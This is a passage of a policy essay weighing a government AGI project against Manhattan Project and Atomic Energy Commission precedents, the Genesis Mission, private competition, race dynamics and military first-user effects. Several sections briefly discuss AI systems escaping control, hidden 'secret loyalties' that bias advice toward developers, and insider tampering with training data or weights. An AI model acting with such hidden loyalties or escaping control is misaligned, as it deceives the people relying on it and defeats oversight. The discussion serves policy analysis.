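The Korean War led to the first transfers. In the summer of 1950, Truman let the Air Force and Navy take bombs without their nuclear cores to Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier. The table lists the main decisions about custody, with stockpile totals from the Department of Defense history.

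| Date | President's decision | Total stockpile at the end of June that year |
|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | Truman refuses to give the military custody | 56 |
| April 1951 | Truman gives the Air Force a small number of nuclear cores | 438 |
| September 1952 | Truman agrees that the military should hold all weapons abroad, and as many at home as readiness requires | 832 |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower approves cores to match the bombs already deployed without them | 1,161 |
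| August 1955 | Eisenhower leaves only the largest of the deployed weapons, above 600 kilotons, with the AEC | 2,280 |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower gives the military all deployed weapons | 12,305 |

Truman had made the 1951 decision before he called in Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor. In 1961, Belk sent President Kennedy's national security adviser a short history of the dispute, *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. According to the memorandum, Dean considered the transfer the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve.

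The largest bombs show how weak civilian custody could become. From 1955 the AEC posted small teams of civilians at military bases to keep custody of them. The Pentagon complained that the rules slowed its crews and that a civilian aboard a warship might reveal what the ship carried. In 1956 the AEC agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships and aircraft, and early the next year Eisenhower extended this to every base. The AEC still had formal custody, but the officers holding the bombs belonged to the forces that would drop them.

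The military had grounds for its complaints. A practice alert in June 1955 had exposed serious delays in handing over weapons in an emergency. In April 1956, Eisenhower responded by arranging for the AEC's entire remaining stock to be transferred automatically if certain senior commanders declared a defense emergency. By the 1961 fiscal year the AEC held less than 10 percent of the stockpile, which the historian Alex Wellerstein puts at around 18,000 weapons in 1961.

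Civilian custody of the bomb ended for several reasons, not through a single decision. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, attributes the change to the Cold War, to later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and to changes in bomb design. Civilians could store the removable core of an early bomb in a separate building, but later designs sealed the core inside. Wellerstein adds that engineers could have kept the core removable if civilian custody had been the main concern.

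### Who decided how many bombs to build

The AEC kept the factories, but the military increasingly determined what they made. At first, planners based the size of the stockpile on what the plants could produce. In May 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided they needed far more bombs than that, and the AEC had to plan another uranium plant and redesign a reactor. Lilienthal thought the requirement was arbitrary. He feared that the new defense secretary, Louis Johnson, did not intend to let the AEC see the war planning behind it.

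Anders and colleagues describe what followed. In October 1950 Truman approved an expansion that cost $1.4 billion, as much as all the Manhattan Project's facilities. In January 1952 the National Security Council approved another for $4.9 billion. A March 1953 agreement required the AEC to develop and produce weapons to the Pentagon's specifications. The Pentagon had no obvious limit on how many weapons it wanted. In congressional hearings later in the decade, General James Gavin said the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. The country never built anywhere near that many, so presidents and budgets did set some limit.

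The military customer was not responsible for all of this. The civilian overseers in Congress, who might have restrained it, often shared its aims. McMahon, whose law had put civilians in charge, asked the AEC what it would cost to raise production capacity by as much as 150 percent. When the physicist Edward Teller could not persuade the AEC to open a second weapons laboratory, he took his campaign to the Joint Committee and the Pentagon. The AEC gave way, and the laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. The Soviet bomb and the Korean War would also have pushed any American agency to build more.

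### Would an AGI agency do better?

Civilian ownership of the bomb survived mostly as a formality. The law made defense the main purpose of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and each transfer of weapons needed only the president's order. The AEC also had few other customers before commercial nuclear power existed. An AGI agency could differ on all three points. Congress could give it a broader purpose and require a vote before the agency transferred model weights to the military. Most importantly, other departments would want the product from the first day, and if they had their own budgets and guaranteed shares of the computing power, they would have a reason to resist a military takeover.

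In one respect, a civilian agency would find it harder to keep custody of model weights than of bombs. Giving away a bomb visibly shrinks the agency's stockpile, but if it gave the Pentagon a copy of a model, it would still have its own and might feel that it had lost nothing. It could keep custody by running the model on its own computers and giving the military access, which would be the closest equivalent to AEC custody of bombs.

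The Pentagon could then reuse Nichols's argument almost unchanged, since a commander would depend on a system that another agency could switch off. The government already takes this position toward companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires defense and intelligence agencies to make sure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system that their missions depend on. The same reasoning would apply to a civilian agency, although the memorandum's wording does not cover one.

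The case for a civilian builder is stronger when it rests on the builder's mission than on who runs it. An agency that exists to fight wars will judge a new system by how well it helps to fight them, even if civilians run the agency. Civilians already run the Pentagon, and the 1947 law that created the post of defense secretary required a civilian who had not been an active officer in the previous ten years. The Pentagon could therefore fairly object to a case based only on civilian control.

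Even the AEC's losing effort may have been worthwhile. Wellerstein thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to doubt the military's enthusiasm for the bomb, and suspects that a more casual attitude in those early years could have ended in disaster. Nobody can test that suspicion, but complete bombs did stay in civilian custody through the Berlin crisis and into the first year of the Korean War. If the most dangerous period with AGI is short, delaying military control by a few years might be most of what a civilian agency needs to achieve.

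### The Genesis Mission

The AEC's work eventually passed to the Department of Energy, which now leads the Genesis Mission, the largest civilian AI program in the US government. President Trump launched the mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The department is to combine federal computing, data and research resources in one AI platform.

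None of these goals is AGI, although the department now uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for the projects. Genesis is a useful test of how civilian a civilian builder would be. The department owns the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which design the country's nuclear weapons, and one of its agencies, the National Nuclear Security Administration, maintains the stockpile. That agency's head, Brandon Williams, said Genesis would be "turning science and innovation into security", according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. In his order, Trump compared the program's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, as Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* notes. Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked both the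 Manhattan Project and Apollo.

The work announced so far looks mostly civilian. The Department of Energy made its first awards, worth $320 million, in December 2025, and Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported that they went largely to the national laboratories. The department published 26 scientific and technical challenges for the program in February 2026. The largest round of awards came in July and covered energy, basic science and national security. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the projects, but Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, lists their subjects as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. In October the department added 18 awards, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*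 (2026). A public list of awards would leave out classified work.

NSPM-11 gives the military a firmer claim on the program. It requires the energy secretary to use Genesis to develop ways of "applying AI to national security missions". It also gave the secretary until early October 2026 to start exchanging data and models with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. More generally, agencies that build their own AI when commercial products are unsuitable must share it, where possible, across the "national security enterprise", which the White House defines broadly enough to include any agency with a national security role. If the Department of Energy trained a powerful model for national security work, the Pentagon could therefore expect a copy or access without a new law. The AEC resisted similar requests for several years, but the energy secretary already has instructions to cooperate.

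Genesis also has less legal protection than the AEC had. An act of Congress gave the AEC its own commissioners and a dedicated congressional committee, whereas an executive order created Genesis and another could redirect it. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the program, told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that Genesis needed a bipartisan law and more research money to outlast political changes. In June he was still discussing such a law with members of both houses.

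Genesis is small beside the precedents its founders invoke. Several agencies have committed about $5 billion to it, roughly a twentieth of what Chessen and Martell estimate Apollo would cost in a single year today. Even that sum has caused friction, and in a November 2026 interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis. Unless Congress provides more money for civilian science, the national security missions NSPM-11 has assigned to Genesis may become the easiest way to pay for its growth.

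## The case against a single national project

Both the defense plan and the civilian plan would put the country's most advanced AI work into one project. Some critics would rather leave that work with several private companies and have the government buy what it needs. Others think no country should race to build AGI, whoever builds it. The two groups disagree with each other almost as much as with the project's supporters. Barnett and Scher, who favor an international halt, call continued private development under light regulation "extremely unsafe".

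### Several builders and one buyer

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single American project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define a single project as one organization doing all the large-scale training, because the government has merged its competitors into it or shut them down. Several companies under strict regulation would still count as several projects. Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. They are very unsure of this, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should feel confident a single project would be good.

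Competing labs have the expertise to catch one another misbehaving, and they gain customers by doing so. Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases that make an AI system favor its developers or some small group. Such a system might give advice that looks sound but tends to serve those it favors. If only one organization could build these systems, few people outside it would know how to find the bias.

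Competition also spreads access, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses business to one that sells. A single project would have no such pressure, so its staff and sponsor could end up with far more capable AI than anyone else. The project would also grow closer to the government, because it would get all the presidential attention that several companies would otherwise have to share. That would make the project and the government less able to check each other. In a defense project the ties would be closer still, because the same agency would pay for the system and use it first.

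The government could avoid some of this by licensing many companies to adapt and sell a single project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby or to invest in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson object that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling goes out of business, whereas an agency that stops sharing its models might only have to cite national security. This is a good point, though competition depends on policy too. A president could try to merge the companies under emergency powers, but that would be slower and more public than changing a project's internal rules.

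Competition among AI labs does more to protect people from the lab that builds a model than from the military that buys it. Rival labs can test a model that is sold to the public, but not a version that runs only on a classified network. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for the Pentagon to replace one that objects to a use, as it set out to do with Anthropic in 2026.

### The race with China and the security of the weights

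Hadshar and Davidson think a single project could either slow the race with China or speed it up. Pooling the country's chips would probably increase the American lead, and a long lead would give the United States time to pause when its AI reaches a dangerous stage. But China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could reduce the gain from pooling chips. And if the government had justified the project by the need to beat China, it would find a pause hard to defend politically, even if it had time for one.

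They are also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would also attract more serious attempts at theft, and perhaps earlier ones. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper argued that several projects would still be easier to steal from. Suppose a spy has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three companies, the spy has to divide the effort, and the chance of success against each falls to 33 percent, but the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and that all three companies have similar models.

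One of the authors replied that several projects do not need to be as secure as a single project, only secure enough, and expected the government could give two to five projects strong protection. This is plausible, but "secure enough" is a demanding standard if the thief is a state that considers the theft a matter of survival.

### Is a national project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge whatever anyone prefers, which would make much of this comparison pointless. Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts his main premises, including that AI will automate all cognitive jobs and become essential to military competition, but denies that a takeover follows. Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet the government mostly buys them and is often not even the largest customer. The B-2 bomber depends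 on electricity and jet engines, but nobody can build one without the blueprints and the right engineers. The government can therefore leave most of the supply chain open and guard the last few steps. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of their supply chain.

Tabarrok thinks AI will resemble electricity if a model needs a lot of extra work before it is useful in a war. He takes his evidence from Aschenbrenner's own essay. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 percent of the tasks alone, but 14 to 23 percent inside Devin, a program that let it work as an agent. An intelligence agency could buy the general model, connect it to secret data and tools on its own network, and classify only the result. The agency would then control its own applications without owning the model or directing the company that built it.

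The Pentagon's use of commercial models on classified networks fits this prediction well. The comparison with electricity has become weaker, though, because newer models need much less help from surrounding software than GPT-4 did. A stolen jet engine is still a long way from a bomber, whereas someone who steals a capable model's weights may need only computing power and some inexpensive software to use them. The government therefore has a strong reason to help companies guard their weights, but it can do so without running the companies.

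Rising costs might also leave only one company able to afford to train AGI. Hadshar and Davidson think higher costs would reduce the number of companies building it, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can each train one, split the revenue evenly, and make a profit.

### Companies also concentrate power and race

Leaving AGI to companies could give a chief executive the power that critics do not want a president to have. Hadshar takes this danger seriously in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), written with the philosopher William MacAskill. They consider a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. A company's AGI would by default obey the company's chief executive or board. The chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if neither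 happened, power would belong to the largest shareholders. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect the government to intervene before long, which would produce a hastily set up government project anyway.

They say this scenario makes a government-led project more desirable, but not that such a project is better overall. They also offer a partial counterargument, that a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can seize it. Nobody in the country has that power over a government-led project.

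The rest of the reply relies on regulation. In their comparison, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the leading company could be required to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit how far ahead any company could get. Companies could also be required to get a central body's approval before training much more capable systems, which would reduce the pressure to race. Hadshar and Davidson admit that good regulation is hard and might fail.

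Another objection is that each additional project adds another chance of disaster. If one project had a 5 percent chance of producing an AI that escaped control, three independent projects would have a combined chance of about 14 percent. The commenter who made this argument thought any rules strict enough to solve the problem would amount to central control. The authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, and that one success could help everyone. In a later exchange one of them, apparently, had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. The case for private builders may therefore be a case for two or three of them, under much closer supervision than they have now.

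MacAskill himself tentatively prefers a single project shared by several democracies. Under his proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders could shut down the project's data centers. This would restrain an American president more than a national project would, but MacAskill worries that it could be bureaucratic and could concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

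### How a race could defeat itself

Critics who oppose any race usually write about superintelligence, which advocates of racing hope AGI will lead to. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the advocates' assumptions that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to protect themselves. They argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous even for the country that leads it.

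Superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage only if it could overcome nuclear deterrence. In that case, China and Russia would have as strong a reason to stop an American project as the United States had to start it. They might decide that a limited attack on data centers or chip factories was less risky than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. Better security would not remove the danger, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not keep up by stealing the project's results.

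A country could escape this only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how close it was, or expected to win the race themselves. If they did not understand it, they would not be racing, so the country would not need to race them. The project would be hard to hide from them because its data centers would be so large. If they expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

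Racing also makes it harder to keep control of the system. For the advantage to be decisive, the AI would have to improve too quickly for other countries to catch up, which would leave researchers very little time to learn how to control it. If they failed, the escaped system would by assumption be stronger than any army. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it could threaten democracy at home.

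The argument is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to strengthen countries gradually, as electricity did, but that person also has little reason to want a crash program.

Barnett and Scher reach a similar conclusion by listing failures that would each keep a US national project from reaching its goal. The project could lose its lead, let dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists, start a war, run into technical limits, lose control of its AI, fail to turn the AI into a decisive advantage, or end in a seizure of power at home. The table gives their risk ratings for four scenarios. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with a harmful regime or set of values.

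| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Private companies, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |

Barnett and Scher judge that a national project does better than private companies only on misuse, because fewer people would have the models. They also see a possible benefit if the government later wanted to halt AI development. Having already brought development together, it would have fewer developers to stop, and the project could turn to building the technology needed to enforce the halt.

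### Sabotage or a matching effort

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals would sabotage a national project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They picture the proposed Manhattan Project as a desert compound, visible to satellites, where many of the best researchers would necessarily be Chinese nationals. China would have to worry both that the project would succeed and that the Americans would lose control of the AI.

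They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival would start with spying, then use well-placed or extorted insiders to tamper secretly with training data or model weights. If that failed, it could attack power and cooling systems with malware and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centers. Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which would make quiet sabotage hard to recognize. Building the data centers deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop hackers or disloyal employees.

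To keep the standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers far from cities, inspections, and agreements not to fortify the largest sites. This conflicts directly with the plan by Harris and Harris, who want much better protected data centers and attacks on rival AI programs from the first day. Protection that an American security official considers basic could look to a Chinese official like a sign that the United States was preparing to pull far ahead in AI.

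Barnett and Scher expect other countries to see a national project as a program to build threatening weapons, especially if the government called it a Manhattan Project. A military sponsor would make this misunderstanding more likely. Barnett and Scher think China might respond with its own race or with threats of sabotage. A civilian sponsor might reduce the alarm, but probably not by much. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a rival with vastly more powerful AI an emergency in itself, and they already describe the largest corporate efforts as AI Manhattan Projects. If they are right, private companies close to superintelligence could provoke the same response.

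Countries have more often tried to match a rival's weapons program than to attack it. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb by stealing its secrets and building its own. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but did not do it. The Stuxnet malware did sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment program, but Iran could not retaliate as a nuclear power could. An American AGI project would more likely face theft and a Chinese competitor than missiles, at least until it seemed close to success.

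Threats of sabotage could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual threats would slow both sides' AI development. But if AI projects became very hard to hack, missile strikes would be the only credible threat left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Preparing for such threats would be part of the project's job, and Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a centralized project includes a division for it.

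### Would other countries hold back too?

The main objection to restraint is that China might not match it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects China to launch "a formidable AGI effort." Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a race for dominance but also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the same capabilities that would trigger it. They think a treaty would be worthless without verification and the threat of force.

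Katzke and Futerman reply that this treats superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. The table uses their illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first. (Read in the usual way, the table in their paper reverses the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text. The version here follows the text.)

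| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. The United States has an expected payoff of 10*p* if it holds back too, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. But this assumes that racing alone is worth 2. If it were worth 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent confident that China would hold back, and if it were worth 10 or more, no amount of confidence would be enough.

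Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. Suppose the United States believes that its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Racing then looks safer. The United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one, unless it also counted the risks of war and of tyranny at home. How much trust a treaty needs therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks its own superintelligence would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

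Much of that trust would have to come from verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because satellites can detect very large data centers. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence. Arms control often fails because inspections reveal too many other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, since it would be separate from most civilian AI and not yet part of the economy. They acknowledge this could change if developers learned to train such systems across many sites or with much less computing power.

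That separation already looks doubtful. American companies train their most capable models as commercial products, and the Pentagon uses commercial models too. An inspector could confirm that a large data center existed, but would find it much harder to show that the next model trained there was only a commercial product. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems could eventually do such inspections and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing any secrets, but they call this idea speculative. Until something like it works, each government would have to rely partly on its own spies and the threat of sabotage to make sure the other complied.

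## Does a military first user change what is built and deployed first?

Military and commercial AI usually start from the same trained model, which is partly why inspectors would struggle to tell them apart. People who favor a defense project find the shared starting point reassuring. Aschenbrenner expects the military to use superintelligence first and companies to sell civilian versions once the danger has passed, so the main loss to civilians would be a delay. Others expect the first customer's needs to shape the technology permanently. If intelligence about rivals guided the research, as Harris and Harris propose, the builders would have spent years on that customer's problems before a hospital got the system.

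A first user can affect deployment, meaning who gets a system and when. It can also affect design, meaning the choices a builder makes before anyone uses the system, such as the training data, the tasks the model is rewarded for and the requests it refuses. Civilians who get a system late only have to wait for it, but waiting does little to fix a system designed for someone else.

### The atomic bomb after Germany

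Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined because they feared Germany would build one first. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called this fear "the main motivation" for the American scientists who had pushed for the work. That motivation ended before the project did. According to FAS (1994), an organization founded by former Manhattan Project scientists, the British discovered in the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. British scientists apparently made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not believe what they heard.

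Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, is the best-known scientist to have left. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home. Security officers produced a thick file that accused him of spying. They soon conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and the official reason for his departure was worry about his wife in Poland.

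This account of Rotblat's departure may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that the biographer Andrew Brown thinks the British partly pushed Rotblat out, because a quarrel with Groves over French scientists gave them a reason to remove anyone who was not British. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Groves's biographer Stan Norris notes that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner. Norris adds that Groves became convinced only around the end of November 1944 that there was no German bomb, and then tried to limit the spread of that news so that the scientists would keep working.

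Most of the scientists kept working. CERN Courier describes a laboratory racing to assemble the bombs, where few people asked whether they should continue. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. Those who had doubts told him they stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory was right, hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers.

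A more organized objection came from the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The committee thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any agreement on nuclear weapons would need. Even if no agreement was possible, they saw a reason to wait, because other countries would start racing later if they were not sure the bomb worked. They also expected officials to argue that Congress and the public would want "a return for their money", and answered that the United States had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them.

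Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, attached a note criticizing the committee for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. A panel of four leading scientists, including Compton and Lawrence, considered the same question. In *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, the panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" but added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised. The Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, agreed with the panel on June 21, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific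 records.

Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. His *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which had 69 co-signers in Chicago, argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified at least until the United States had published its peace terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge before the military stopped the petition from circulating there. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Kenneth Nichols. Groves held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Compartmentalization,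 which gave workers only the information they needed for their jobs, had also kept many of them from knowing about the bomb, so they could not object to it.

Civilians shared responsibility for all of this. The Interim Committee was almost entirely civilian, as the Nuclear Museum notes, and the panel that rejected a demonstration was made up of scientists. The project's supervising committee had discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target as early as May 1943, so the purpose changed much more for the scientists than for the sponsor. A civilian agency might well have made the same decisions in the middle of a world war.

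The episode is still a warning to anyone who would join an AGI project for one particular reason, such as beating China. The sponsor had no obligation to stop when the original reason disappeared, and the people who noticed had no way to make it reconsider. It could also change the target without building a new bomb. An AGI would be even easier to repurpose, because it could do many kinds of work from the start.

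### The Navy's submarine reactor and civilian nuclear power

Nuclear power offers better evidence that a first user can affect design. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and spent heavily on developing it for submarines. He presents the case as an example of technological lock-in, in which a technology takes over a market because it got ahead early, even if another would have been better.

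Lock-in depends on increasing returns, which means that a technology gets better or cheaper as more people use it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first light-water reactor costs 100, the first reactor of a rival design costs 90, and each design becomes 10 percent cheaper whenever the number built doubles. If the Navy has already built eight light-water reactors, the eighth cost 100 × 0.9³, or about 73. A power company choosing between light water at 73 and the rival at 90 buys light water, which makes light-water reactors cheaper still. The rival design would have been cheaper at the same stage, with its eighth reactor costing about 66, but nobody has a reason to pay for the first seven.

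Experience also reduces uncertainty. A power company that borrows money to build a plant will prefer a reactor design with an operating record, even if engineers expect another to perform better.

The Navy chose light-water reactors because they could be made compact enough for a submarine, and the enriched uranium they required was available from plants built for the bomb. A power station on land has plenty of room, and cost matters more. But when the government wanted a civilian plant quickly in the 1950s, it turned to Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval reactor program, which adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had both built reactors for the Navy, later sold light-water plants to power companies.

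Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* supports much of this account. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, and light water was not an obvious choice over them or over heavy-water reactors. Factors other than the technology largely decided the outcome.

It is harder to say whether the world ended up with a worse reactor, because the rivals never received the same investment and nobody knows how good they would have become. Military needs also shaped at least one rival. Britain's first gas-cooled power station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 mainly to make plutonium for bombs. Without the US Navy, power companies might have inherited a design that suited a different military customer. The Navy's safety record with its reactors is a separate matter, since a design can serve its first user very well and still be a poor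 fit for the next.

A power station runs for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months, so civilians would not be stuck with a poorly chosen model for long. The training data, the tests and the staff's skills would last longer, because developers reuse them to build the next model. If a project spent three years collecting examples of cyberattacks and learning to score them, improving its next model at cyberattack would take less work than starting on drug trials. The same mechanism favored the Navy's reactor, and it could delay progress in medicine even if nobody decided to neglect it.

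### Integrated circuits

The best example for the other side is the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip. In the early 1960s the circuits were too expensive for most civilian products, but the Air Force bought them for the Minuteman II missile and NASA for the Apollo guidance computer. The economist John Tilton gave these figures for US production in his 1971 study of the semiconductor industry, *International Diffusion of Technology*.

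| Year | US production | Average price per circuit | Military share of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

The price of the circuits fell by about 95 percent in six years, while annual production rose from roughly 80,000 to more than 130 million. The military's share shrank even though it kept buying more, because civilian demand grew much faster. The military's early orders had paid for the factories and the experience that made the circuits cheap. Part of the fall in price came from Fairchild, one of the main manufacturers, which in 1964 began to sell some circuits below cost to win civilian customers.

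Early military demand for chips did little harm to later buyers because they wanted much the same thing as the military. Missiles and computers both need small, light and reliable electronics. Chip makers could also bring out a new design every year or two, so any civilians who wanted something different didn't have to wait decades for it.

The armed forces were much less successful when they tried to direct the research. The Army backed "micromodules", stacks of tiny components developed with RCA, and the Air Force backed a more radical approach called molecular electronics at Westinghouse. Both lost out to the circuits that engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild had invented. The case is therefore a better argument for a military that buys early from several competing companies than for one that sponsors a single project and decides what to build.

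### How quickly the Pentagon gets new models

Pentagon policy in 2026 resembles the integrated-circuit case more than the Manhattan Project, since it mostly involves buying what companies have already made. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his AI office to get the newest commercial models to the military within 30 days of their public release. He made this a main criterion for buying future models. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Courtney calls the strategy "an unambiguous mandate for wartime speeds of AI adoption".

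The strategy has seven leading projects, each with one person in charge and monthly progress reports. Three are for fighting wars, two for intelligence and two for general use across the department.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways to fight with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
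| Ender's Foundry | AI improves military simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence about an enemy leads to new weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | AI helps make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Three million civilian and military staff get access to commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take over parts of office work |

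Hegseth gave each project six months to show something to the people who would use it. He also gave every military service, combat command and defense agency 30 days to name at least three projects to follow. The Department of War tracks how fast each project deploys its systems because "speed wins; speed dominates", as Hegseth puts it in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

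A military user in a hurry gives less weight to caution. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", which presumably covers AI systems that do not do quite what their users intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. This haste affects the safeguards around a model more than the model itself.

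The 30-day target also shows that the military is far from being the first user, because the 30 days start when the public gets the model, and the developer's own staff have had it for longer. The White House has also given two instructions that would be unnecessary if agencies already got the best models first. In the June memorandum NSPM-11, it ordered defense and intelligence agencies to change their purchasing within 120 days, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between their staff and the public. The memorandum's section on adoption calls for the most advanced models to be broadly available to national security staff "without delay".

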